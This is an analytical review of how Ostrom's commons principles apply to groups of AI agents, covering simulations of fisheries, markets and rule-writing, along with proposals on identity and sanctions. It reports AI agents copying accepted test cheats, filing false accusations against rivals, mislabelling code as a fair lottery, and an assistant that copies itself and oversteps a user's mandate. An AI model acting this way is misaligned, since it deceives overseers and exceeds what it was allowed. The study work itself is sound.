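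Warnings from other agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating from 54 in 84 (64 per cent) to 18 in 84 (21 per cent). Once the record showed that it had been accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

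The choice of model mattered as much as the institution. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. When monitoring approves a violation by mistake, that can do more harm than the violation itself, because other agents treat the approval as a precedent.

### False accusations

Monitoring by other users also depends on their honesty. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another in three simulations: a fishery, a social network with rival advertisers, and a market for chatbots. Half the agents were bad actors, some trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code and others told to win at all costs.

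At first, a single report permanently removed the accused agent. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the specially trained bad actors filed many false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Its catch depended on the stock, so it had a selfish reason to stop others from overfishing, much as the fishers of Alanya had a reason to defend their turns. This is encouraging for monitoring by users, but agents ordered to win at all costs accused everyone, and most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

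Adding a small language model to check each accusation improved results in nearly every setting. When nobody checks sanctions, agents use them to compete against each other. Valencia's farmers had a court to check accusations, and the experiment is some of the best evidence that AI agents also need Ostrom's principle of conflict resolution.

### Has anyone tested graduation?

None of these experiments compares graduated penalties for overuse with flat penalties of similar severity. Ye and Steinhardt come closest, but their escalating penalty applies to false reports. Each agent has a reputation that determines how much weight its reports carry. It starts at 2/3 and equals

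(2 + v) / (3 + v + b),

where v is the number of its reports that proved true and b is its total of penalty points. In the simple version every false report adds one point. In the escalating version, the first might add three points, the second six and the third nine. For an agent that has never filed a true report, the reputation falls as follows.

| False reports | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
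| One point each | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Three points each | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Three, then six, then nine | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The escalating version separated good agents from bad ones better than the one-point version in 10 of 12 settings, including three of the four in the fishery. But it is also harsher from the first offence, so its advantage could come from severity alone. Comparing it with the flat three-point version would isolate the effect of escalation, but Ye and Steinhardt do this only in theory. They show that an agent whose reports are false half the time would settle at a reputation of 0.25 under the flat version, but would keep losing influence under the escalating one. Penalties for overfishing did not escalate, because the system removed an agent as soon as the checker found it guilty.

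The market experiment used a full range of graduated penalties for the offence itself, but compared them only with no enforcement and with a written ban. A flat fine of 75 per cent might have worked just as well.

The main theoretical argument for light first penalties is that monitors make mistakes. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) contrasts graduated sanctions with the grim trigger, under which one violation ends cooperation for good. Suppose the monitors of the five-user lake wrongly accuse each honest user once in 50 rounds on average. The chance of getting through 12 rounds without a false accusation is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent. A grim trigger would end cooperation in an honest group about 70 per cent of the time, while a graduated system would issue a few undeserved warnings. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that software agents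 that plan ahead will avoid building up a record even if the first penalty is light. The market experiment gives that prediction little support, since its firms collected 427 fines.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) cites Ostrom and includes graduated sanctions in its rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. No agent triggered a sanction in simulations of 500 rounds, because a separate reputation system reduced the influence of badly behaved agents before they had broken enough rules to receive the lowest sanction.

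## Can AI agents make good rules for themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the rules for the agents. Under Ostrom's principle of collective choice, users help write their own rules. This has two advantages among people. Users often know things that an official does not, as the fishers of Alanya did when they mapped their fishing sites, so they may write better rules. People also cooperate more under a rule they have chosen, as Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman found. AI agents might have only one of these advantages.

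### Ostrom's principles as logic

Computer scientists turned Ostrom's principles into software years before language models could act as agents. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis presented a first version at a conference in 2011 and published the journal version, *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, in 2012. They had in mind power grids, cloud computing and similar systems, where decisions come too fast for a human operator and nobody controls all the programs taking part.

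They wrote the rules in the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. This logic let them separate what an agent can physically do from what it has the power to do under the rules. Any program connected to a reservoir may be able to draw water, but a request from a non-member has no effect under the rules. One axiom gives an agent the power to request a share if it is a member, has made no other request that round and is not under a sanction. The other rules have the same form.

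| Principle | How the software expresses it |
|---|---|
| Boundaries | Outsiders apply to join, and a gatekeeper admits them by fixed criteria or at its own discretion |
| Fit with local conditions | The head, an agent that runs the institution, shares out the resource by a method that can change, such as a queue or a ration |
| Collective choice | Each member may vote once while a ballot is open, and the head must declare the result that the votes give |
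| Monitoring | A member serves as monitor and reports the level of the resource and what others take |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence suspends the power to make requests, and repeated offences lead to expulsion |
| Conflict resolution | A member may appeal, and the head may lift the sanction and remove the offence from the record |

The seventh principle, recognition by the government, held automatically because the simulation had no government. Pitt and colleagues left nested institutions for later work.

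Members could change how they shared the resource, but the office of head was fixed. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) give a reason for keeping some rules fixed. They cite Peter Suber's thesis that a system of rules ends in paradox if it allows unrestricted changes to its rules, including the rules for making changes.

### Adding the principles one by one

The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units. The refill rate changed every 50 rounds and was sometimes too low to meet the members' usual requests. Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 rounds. In every setting, half the outsiders took from the pool illegally. The table shows how much the agents used in total, out of a possible 2,002 thousand units or so.

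| Members' behaviour | Principles in force | Thousands of units used |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | Boundaries | 597 |
| | Boundaries and allocation rules | 780 |
| | The same, with voting | 1,993 |
| Half may cheat, and some make honest mistakes | Boundaries, allocation rules and voting | 765 |
| | The same, with monitoring and expulsion for a first offence | 1,000 |
| | The same, with graduated sanctions instead | 1,537 |
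| | The same, with appeals | 1,581 |

Voting produced the largest gain, but probably not because the members were choosing for themselves. Every round, each member voted for a queue if the pool was nearly full and for a ration otherwise. In the runs without voting, an outside authority chose between the two in the same way, but only once every 50 rounds. It might have done just as well if it had checked the pool every round.

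Expelling members for a first offence protected most pools, but it removed far more than the 50 members inclined to cheat, because it also caught members who had made mistakes. Graduated sanctions kept many more members, and no pool ran dry. This gives some support to light first penalties, though Pitt and colleagues had programmed their agents so that they could become more honest after a suspension. Appeals kept still more members but let some real cheats off, and a few pools ran dry.

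Monitoring could also ruin an institution. Checking one member used 50 units, about as much as a member requested in a round, so checking a tenth of the members used 500 units every round. When all members were honest, this emptied the pool before round 150 in every run, although no pool ran dry without monitoring. The same amount of monitoring more than doubled what the agents could use when half the members might cheat.

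Pitt and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. In their simulation, honest groups did best with only three of the principles. The results also depend on how the researchers programmed the agents' honesty, votes and reactions to punishment. The agents chose rules from a list and could not invent their own.

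### Laws written in Python

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* lets language models invent rules in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the simulated fishery. Five copies of one model share the lake. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round and starves if it falls short and has no savings.

After fishing and talking, any agent may propose a law as a short Python program. The system first runs the program on a copy of the fishery. If the program breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating fish from nothing, the agent that proposed it gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it. Laws can limit catches, set penalties, move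 fish between accounts or remove a member.

Rehm tested eight models at three levels of scarcity, with five runs of each model at each level. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had voted somebody out.

| The lake's capacity | Sustainable yield per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
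| Falls to 65 tons | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 tons | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

At the middle level, five agents could barely survive if they saved some of the early surplus. At the lowest level, the lake could feed only four in the long run.

The improvement under abundance is uncertain. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. This difference would be significant as a single test (p = 0.035), but it was not significant after Rehm corrected for the six tests he ran (p = 0.21). Under scarcity there was no clear gain.

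The effect of laws also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B all reached five out of five with laws, and GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3 failed every time under abundance. Without laws, its agents never took more than the sustainable yield, and some starved because they caught too little, even though the lake was full.

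Rehm did not give any group a good law written by an outsider, such as a limit of 10 tons each. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that agents can write useful laws, but no evidence that their laws are better than an outsider's.

### Laws that the agents voted down

The agents made 2,171 proposals in these runs and passed 531 of them. Nearly half of the proposals were limits on catches, and 35 per cent of those passed. Another 17 per cent would have removed a member immediately, so voters could see on the ballot who would be removed. Only 1.6 per cent of these removal proposals passed.

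Rehm concludes that when the lake could not feed everyone, the vote kept the groups from saving themselves more than a lack of ideas did. The agents did rarely accept removals, but many of the proposals were poor. Even at its lowest capacity the lake could feed four members, yet 91 of the 118 proposals that named members to remove would have removed two or more at once. Voters had good reason to reject at least some of these.

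The agents wrote nearly all their removal laws without naming anyone, and a test run then showed whom each law would remove. At the lowest capacity, without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time if it would remove only others, and 19 per cent if it would remove them.

Only one law in these runs removed several named members. It passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five members, including its author. The run then reached the end without starvation. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code sorted members by how long they had been in the game. All five had probably been there equally long, in which case the remaining member was whoever came first on the list. The voters could not have checked the code because they had seen only a summary and the effects.

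Agents have also avoided punishing one another in a game without starvation. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents wrote by deliberation with rules that an outside optimisation program evolved. In one public-goods game, the evolved rule had each agent spend a token on punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. A rule the agents wrote set a minimum contribution of 1 per cent of a player's wealth, with shortfalls to be deducted automatically, but nothing in the simulation could deduct them. In Ostrom's laboratory, most of the human groups that could vote on fines adopted them and imposed the fines themselves.

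### More thought, or more fish

Extended reasoning was one of two changes that helped at the lowest capacity. With it, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, compared with one of 40 without it. The agents passed 62 per cent of their proposals, up from 24 per cent, and 47 removal laws, up from five. All 11 successful groups had removed a member.

The other change gave the agents a shared treasury of 100 tons at the start. At its lowest, the lake was 7 tons short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for the whole game, but only if the agents passed a law to share it out. Again 11 of 40 runs succeeded, and 10 of those groups kept all five members. Proposals to remove members almost disappeared. But all 11 successes came from three models, so a treasury does not help a group that cannot legislate well enough to use it.

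Rehm also let a single agent pass laws without a vote. Six of 40 runs then succeeded, which is not a clear improvement on the one that succeeded with voting. This suggests that the vote was not the only obstacle, although the single lawmakers also passed fewer laws than the majorities had.

### One law, two ballots

To find out why agents passed some removal laws and rejected others, Rehm took a law that one group had passed and put it to a vote again under controlled conditions. When the stock fell to a set level, this law cut every catch to the minimum for survival and removed anyone who had still fallen short. He varied that level so that the removal would happen either immediately, in which case the ballot named the agent to be removed, or only if the lake declined further, in which case the ballot listed no effects.

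Agents approved the immediate removal 8 per cent of the time and the deferred one 55 per cent of the time. Delay made little difference to a matching law that protected the same member, which they approved 60 per cent of the time when it was immediate and 63 per cent when it was deferred. Two thirds of the agents who saw the usual summary of the deferred removal law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not simply overlooked it. When agents were shown the full code, approval fell to 4 per cent for the immediate removal and 35 per cent for the deferred one.

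A follow-up test separated the delay from the name.

| Approval of the removal | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Happens now | 15% | 9% |
| Happens later, if the lake declines | 55% | 33% |

In this test, delaying the removal affected approval more than naming the victim did. Naming the victim of a delayed removal reduced approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter, but by only about 6 when it was someone else.

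Rehm takes this as evidence that the form of a choice matters more to agents than their ethical beliefs. A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap: a removal that happens only if the lake falls to 10 tons is milder than a removal today, because it may never happen. Agents passed 66 deferred removal laws across all of Rehm's games, and the group later removed someone in only 24 cases.

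### A sentence in the prompt

Wording alone also changed votes. In another test, the proposal was always a law that removed one named member, and Rehm added a short note at the start of the prompt. The eight models cast 5,760 votes. The second column below covers all three levels of scarcity, and the third covers only the case where the lake cannot feed everyone.

| Note added to the prompt | Approved removing another agent | Approved their own removal |
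|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 34% |
| Sacrifice for the community is a virtue | 56% | 91% |
| Put your own survival first | 63% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 40% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and an earlier warning | 22.5% | 14% |

The 91 per cent is probably the most such a note can achieve, because the note also endorsed removals and promised rewards for sacrifice. Even so, the range from 2.5 to 91 per cent makes it hard to say that these models have any settled willingness to give up their place. By writing the prompt, an operator can largely decide how a self-governing group will vote on such a law before the group meets.

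The note about violations and warnings allowed removal only under certain conditions, and the proposed law met none of them. An agent that voted no was arguably following a higher rule, as a court does when it strikes down an unlawful expulsion. The note protected the other agent better than a warning that that agent would die. Fixed procedural rules may therefore restrain a majority more reliably than appeals to sympathy, though the test used only one law.

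### Voting for a leader

Agents can also elect a leader instead of choosing a law. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. In the main version, four of the eight agents were candidates, with prompts that gave them personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. In each of six rounds, the candidates proposed plans for the resource and the other four agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group but was not binding, and each agent still chose its own catch in private. The winner then saw what everyone had taken and could report it truthfully or not.

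The researchers ran 640 simulations, some with 20 agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without a leader and survived 128.6 per cent longer. They also harvested 16.7 per cent more than groups whose leader was fixed from the start and survived about 35 per cent longer.

The second comparison depends on which fixed leader a group had. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful.

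| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A fixed prosocial leader did better on average than elected leaders, but elections usually kept bad leaders out. Voters mostly chose altruistic or prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes. This helps when nobody knows in advance which agent would lead well.

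The comparison with leaderless groups is less informative because several things changed at once. Groups with elections also had a plan, a report on the catch and four candidates with distinct personalities, while leaderless groups had only neutral agents. Keeping the same eight agents and choosing the leader by lot would show how much the voting itself contributed.

### Do agents keep the rules they make?

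None of these experiments shows whether taking part in rule-making makes agents more willing to follow the rules, as it does with people. In Rehm's fishery the laws are code, and by default the software takes back whatever an agent catches above its limit. Pitt and colleagues set their agents' honesty in advance. Faulkner and colleagues left agents free to ignore the winner's plan, but did not give other groups the same plan without an election. Gupta and colleagues' simulated villages lasted longer when they could vote on a shared rule, but no village received that rule from outside. So far researchers have mostly tested whether agents' institutions produce good results, which is only one of the two advantages people get from collective choice.

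Who made a rule may affect whether agents follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) proposes that a rule's source affects compliance separately from its content, and notes that earlier work had not systematically tested this or rival theories on language models. Models learn from human writing, in which people often defend rules they voted for and resent rules that others impose. But an agent that only imitates this pattern may stop complying when its prompt no longer mentions the vote.

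Agents can also obey rules they did not help make. In Abdullah X's trials with a confidential file, agents without rules never broke the policy when obeying it was easy, but broke it in 21 per cent of trials when the permitted route was least attractive. The researcher's detailed instructions prevented every violation even under that condition, so a vote could not have improved compliance.

A fair test would therefore need a rule that agents often break when someone else imposes it, such as the written ban on collusion that had little effect in the market experiment. Researchers could let groups vote on the rule and then decide at random whether the vote counts, as Dal Bó and his colleagues did with people. The agents would also need to be able to break the rule, because if code made violations impossible, researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were willing to comply.

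## Which principles survive when the users are software?

The villagers Ostrom studied each had one body, lived among neighbours who remembered what they had done, and lost something when they were fined. These facts go unstated in her principles because they were true in every village she studied. They are often not true of AI agents, which an operator can copy, rename or reset in seconds. In other respects agents are easier to govern than villagers, because a computer can count everything they take.

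| Principle | What it relies on among people | Do AI agents meet the condition? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | A user is one person or household, and strangers stand out | No, because operators can create agents at will | Membership and shares for operators |
| 2. Local fit and fair contributions | Users know the place, and work costs them effort | Partly: agents can read the data, but their work is cheap | Limits that follow measured supply, and payment by operators |
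| 3. Collective choice | Each voter counts once and thinks separately | No, because copies multiply votes and tend to agree | One vote per operator |
| 4. Monitoring | Users can see one another at work | Often better than people, if all use passes through one gate | Shared logs |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Offenders remember a penalty and mind it | Only some do | Penalties for the operator, automatic limits for the agent |
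| 6. Conflict resolution | Judges are quick enough and independent | They are quick, but may share the same errors | An automatic pause, then an appeal to people |
| 7. Recognition of rights | The government knows who the community is | Rarely | Contracts between operators and with the supplier |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Each layer has stable members | Yes, if the layers consist of operators | Agents within firms, firms within a pool |

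Researchers have tested few of the replacements in the last column.

### One firm, 48 agents

Suppose five firms jointly buy access to a data service that answers up to 10,000 API calls a day. Each firm runs eight agents. The firms' rule divides the calls equally among the agents, so each agent gets 250 and each firm 2,000. One firm then copies its agents until it has 48.

| | Agents in the pool | Calls per agent | Calls for the copying firm | Calls for each other firm |
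|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 250 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One firm copies | 80 | 125 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| All five firms copy | 240 | about 42 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Like the sixth user of the lake, the copying firm has broken no rule. If the other firms do the same, each firm is back at 2,000 calls but pays for six times as many agents.

They may not stop there. Suppose that running a copy costs a firm as much as 10 calls are worth. A firm with n agents, facing four rivals with m agents each, gets

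10,000 × n / (n + 4m)

calls and pays the equivalent of 10n. The race ends when each firm has 160 agents, because then nobody gains by adding or removing one. By that point each firm spends the value of 1,600 calls on agents in order to hold a share of 2,000. Cheaper copies do not reduce the waste. If a copy cost only one call, each firm would run 1,600 of them and still spend 1,600.

Assigning the shares to firms removes the gain from adding agents. A firm with 48 agents would have to divide the same 2,000 calls among them, so it would keep the extra 40 only if they were useful. Japanese villages similarly gave the right to use the common land to households, regardless of household size.

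Copying would also distort votes. If every agent could vote on the rules, the copying firm would go from 20 per cent of the votes to 60 per cent, enough to award itself a larger share of the resource.

A determined firm could do the same with companies. If it registered five more, it would count as six of the ten members and get 6,000 calls again. That would be harder than copying agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, estimate that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than creating a false company or stealing a person's identity. The pool would still need to check who owns its members.

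### Telling copies apart

Giving shares to firms avoids having to count agents, but the group still has to trace a harmful act to whoever is behind it. The model is a poor guide because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release share a model hash, a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The paper prefers cryptographic identifiers, which are unique without a central office to issue them. These tell copies apart, but they do not limit copying if an operator can generate as many identifiers as it likes.

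Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's acts to a person or company, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as an entity with stable goals. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. By then, some of the AI agents involved no longer exist. Without thin identity, an investigator cannot assess whether a person was careless.

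They illustrate thick identity with the twins Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, blaming Anna for Betty's offences will not stop Betty. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, punishing only one achieves nothing. The firm's 48 copies resemble twins who share a goal, because when the group suspends one copy, the other 47 carry on with the same work. Rival firms that run the same model resemble twins who are indifferent to each other. A penalty therefore has to cover all the agents that share a goal, and in the pool an agent's goal comes mostly from its firm.

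### Registers and identity codes

Some of the technology for linking agents to operators already exists. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), leading vendors of identity software register every agent and bind it to a verified person or organisation. But the paper argues that accountability does not require revealing who is behind an agent. It cites China's national identity layer for agents, which splits up the information that links an agent to its sponsor.

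A system for companies may be the closest fit for the pool. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a paper from the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide code for organisations. A verifiable version of the code would show who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. Payment networks have gone further. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. But the same researchers describe identity registries on the open internet as largely immature.

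Most government schemes for registering AI agents are still proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections to encourage registration. The European Union requires registration only for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

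On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf, as Teige reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. The first plan covered companies and allowed several agents per person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government then narrowed it to one agent per individual, and that experts warned the plan could create security risks and miss its goals. A limit of one agent would prevent copying, but a scheme that excludes companies could not help the five firms.

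In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government does not yet have a unified system for its own agencies. The April review *AI Identity* (2026) found no federal law on the subject and no technical standard that covers delegating authority to agents from start to finish.

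A register alone would not have protected the pool. All 48 agents could have been registered to the same firm, and the firm would still have taken 6,000 calls under a rule that allotted calls per agent.

### Penalties that matter to someone

People keep a rule partly to avoid fines and partly to protect future cooperation. An agent without memory can't take yesterday's fine into account unless someone mentions it in today's prompt, and a program that stops when its task ends may have no reason to protect future cooperation. But the operator still has both reasons to keep the rule, because they pay the bills and will need API calls next month.

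*Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson's protocol for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, adapts Ostrom's graduated sanctions, with penalties that run from warnings through rate limits and suspensions to bans. Johnson argues that these deter agents that remember and operators who pay attention, because both can see that the next penalty will be worse. If an agent has no memory and its operator ignores messages, sanctions can only limit the damage by slowing the agent down or keeping it out, which works even if the agent doesn't understand why.

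The protocol lets agents and operators look up their standing at any time, so neither can claim not to have known about a sanction. For more severe sanctions, it also notifies the operator, who can then repair the agent. Repair matters because, with containment alone, each offender has to be caught anew, and a new copy of an agent starts without restrictions if the penalty applied only to the old one.

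The argument is sensible, but Johnson's simulation does not test it because no agent triggered a sanction. He suggests the thresholds may have been too lenient. His 100 agents were also simple programs rather than language models. The market experiment with escalating fines is better evidence that language-model agents can respond to penalties, at least when each prompt reminds them of their standing.

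Agents also break rules because of bugs. Johnson treats random errors, such as duplicate submissions, as signs of a fault, and a consistent bias as a sign of intent. He would quarantine a faulty agent by giving its votes less weight and moving its submissions to a slow queue. The fault would go on the agent's record only if the operator failed to repair it in time. A village has less need to distinguish faults from intent, because villagers rarely repeat the same mistake many times in quick succession.

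Arbel and colleagues think penalties for operators will not be enough. An operator may be abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful one cannot check every decision an agent makes. They compare this with a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees committed murder, although the employee could easily have prevented the crime. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, with its own money and computing power. Because agents need computing power for almost any goal, those running the company would have a reason to avoid penalties against it.

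This depends on agents having goals stable enough for a loss to matter to them. An agent with something to lose also has a reason to hide its offences. The pool doesn't need A-corps as long as its five members are easy to find, can pay, and can switch off their own agents.

### Memory and reputation

An operator can rename an agent and delete its memory, so an agent can shed a bad reputation more easily than a villager can. Reid and colleagues therefore make persistent identity a condition for any reputation system. Even under such a system, an agent can behave well for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest.

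*Deliberative Curation* limits newcomers' influence by giving their votes the minimum weight. If that weight were a twentieth of a trusted agent's, 20 new identities would match one trusted agent. Johnson concedes that this is a weak defence when identities cost almost nothing to create. He recommends limiting their creation and charging operators for registration.

Reputation did help in his simulation, where the agents could not create new identities. When 40 per cent of them were honest, 82.6 per cent of the entries the group accepted were good with reputation, compared with 79.1 per cent under a simple majority vote. When only 25 per cent were honest, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 per cent.

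A group of agents also needs records that outlast any one agent. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) treats shared memory itself as a commons, with boundaries, monitoring and a way to settle disputes. In the system it describes, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Important shared memories now need evidence and approval, and a correction replaces an old entry without erasing it.

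Their evidence is a handful of examples from one system, with no comparison group. But it fits Vaid's finding that agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected them. A pool could keep a permanent list of offences and penalties but remove working instructions for committing the offences.

### A complete log

Unlike a village guard, a gate that answers API calls can count every call at almost no extra expense, which makes light penalties more practical. If detection were certain, a fine of just over 2 tons, instead of 4, would deter the lake user who expected the agreement to collapse.

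The advantage disappears when use of the resource does not pass through a single access point. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation normally keeps its own logs, and that nobody can combine them after an incident. They propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to the record but does not prove that the record is true.

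Even a perfect count of API calls leaves out the reasons for them. A Japanese detective could ask villagers why they were cutting poles, but an API log might show 500 calls at midnight without showing whether they prevented a breakdown or repeated a useless search.

Complete logs can also reveal too much. Firms may not want their rivals to see every query. The gate could publish each firm's total and keep the contents private, letting an auditor examine them only in a dispute.

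### Four minutes to empty the pool

Forty agents that each make one call a second would use all 10,000 calls in just over four minutes. Valencia's court could meet only on Thursdays because a crop would usually survive the wait. Fast agents need an automatic limit to act first and people to review it later.

Speed also makes simultaneous reactions more dangerous. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier, push up its price and then all switch again. They recommend compulsory delays between a decision and its effect to give people and other agents time to respond. A delay does little harm when firms change a rule, but delaying every call would make the data service useless.

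Changes in an agent's permissions must take effect quickly too. In another of their examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A sanction could fail in the same way, so the gate should check a firm's standing at every call instead of relying on the firm's agents to do so.

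Agents' speed can make some decisions easier. In *Deliberative Curation*, a new entry might pass if no agent objects within three hours, or six for a sensitive topic. This is reasonable for routine entries that the group can later retract, but a poor way to change the rules, because the people responsible could be asleep for the whole period.

### When the judges are copies

Yuan and colleagues found that copies of one model can divide work well with the right instructions. But their similarity is a weakness when they check one another. If three judges each get 10 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. If they always make the same errors, the vote will be wrong in 10 per cent, the same as a single judge.

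Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each would record a judgement before seeing the others'. In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes until everyone had voted was the most useful part of the protocol. Without it, the share of accepted entries that were good fell by more than eight percentage points. But he had programmed a tenth of the agents to follow the voter with the highest reputation, so hiding votes was bound to have some benefit.

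Hiding votes prevents judges from copying each other, but it doesn't make identical judges independent. Even models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar data. Open discussion has a different risk. In an experiment cited by Reid and colleagues, one persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. People are slower but less likely to share a particular model's error, so they should make the final decision on difficult appeals.

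### Contributions, recognition and layers

Members of the Philippine *zanjeras* contributed weeks of labour in return for water, but an agent's work may cost its operator very little. For a scientific journal for AI agents, Törnberg suggests that operators earn credits when their agents review papers well and spend them when they submit papers. Since agents could produce worthless reviews in bulk, other reviewers would have to check them. He runs such a journal but reports no results from it. For the API pool, money is a simpler contribution because the supplier charges for calls anyway.

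Recognition depends partly on contracts. If the supplier could sell one firm extra capacity from the same pool, the members' own division of the calls would have little effect. Courts might also have to decide who is liable for an agent's mistake. *AI Identity* found that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate, so members would have to assign it in their own agreement.

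Nesting is easier than it was for many villages because each firm can already instruct and stop its agents. The pool needs an agreement among only its five member firms, however many agents they run. The firms can then deal with the supplier as a group.

The principles may still not cover the maintenance of shared values. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares them with a scheme, based on the work of sociologist Talcott Parsons, that divides a society's functions into 16 parts. Ostrom's eight principles match eight of these parts, but none of those concerned with maintaining shared values. The paper found the same gap in the projects around OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. Villages could often take shared values for granted, but the five firms may have only the data service in common.

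### Rules for the pool

The following design applies these lessons to the five firms. Nobody has tried this set of rules, and the numbers are only examples.

**Shares.** Each firm pays a fifth of the bill and gets 1,800 calls a day, which it divides among its agents as it likes. The remaining 1,000 calls form a reserve for urgent work. If the supplier cuts the pool to 8,000 calls, the gate reduces each firm's share to 1,440 and the reserve to 800. A new firm can join only if the members agree and have checked who owns it.

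**Monitoring.** The gate counts each firm's calls and publishes the totals every hour. It refuses a firm's 1,801st call unless the firm has a grant from the reserve, so no penalty is needed for exceeding the basic share. The gate cannot detect when a firm describes routine work as urgent to draw on the reserve, so an auditor paid by all five firms compares a sample of reserve requests with the firms' logs.

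**Sanctions.** Suppose a false request gains 200 calls, and the auditor detects half of all false requests. The penalty grows with each false request the auditor proves within 90 days.

| Proven false requests | Penalty for the firm | Average gain from making a false request at this step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 calls | +100 calls |
| Second | 600 calls | −100 calls |
| Third | 1,800 calls | −700 calls |

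After a fourth, the other firms vote on whether to exclude the offender from the reserve.

The first penalty alone does not deter a purely selfish firm. On average, such a firm would gain 400 calls from two false requests before the auditor caught it, then lose 200 and stop. The pool therefore loses about 200 calls per dishonest firm, or 2 per cent of one day's supply. The benefit of this lenient first penalty is that an honest firm that makes a mistake loses little.

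This works only if the record follows the firm. If it followed the agent, the firm could replace the agent after every penalty and stay at the first step. It would gain an average of 100 calls from every false request for as long as the rule lasted. The gate also includes the firm's standing in each reply, so even an agent without memory can take it into account.

If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the gate pauses it after 100 identical calls and alerts the firm. The pause counts as an offence only if the firm restarts the agent without repairing it.

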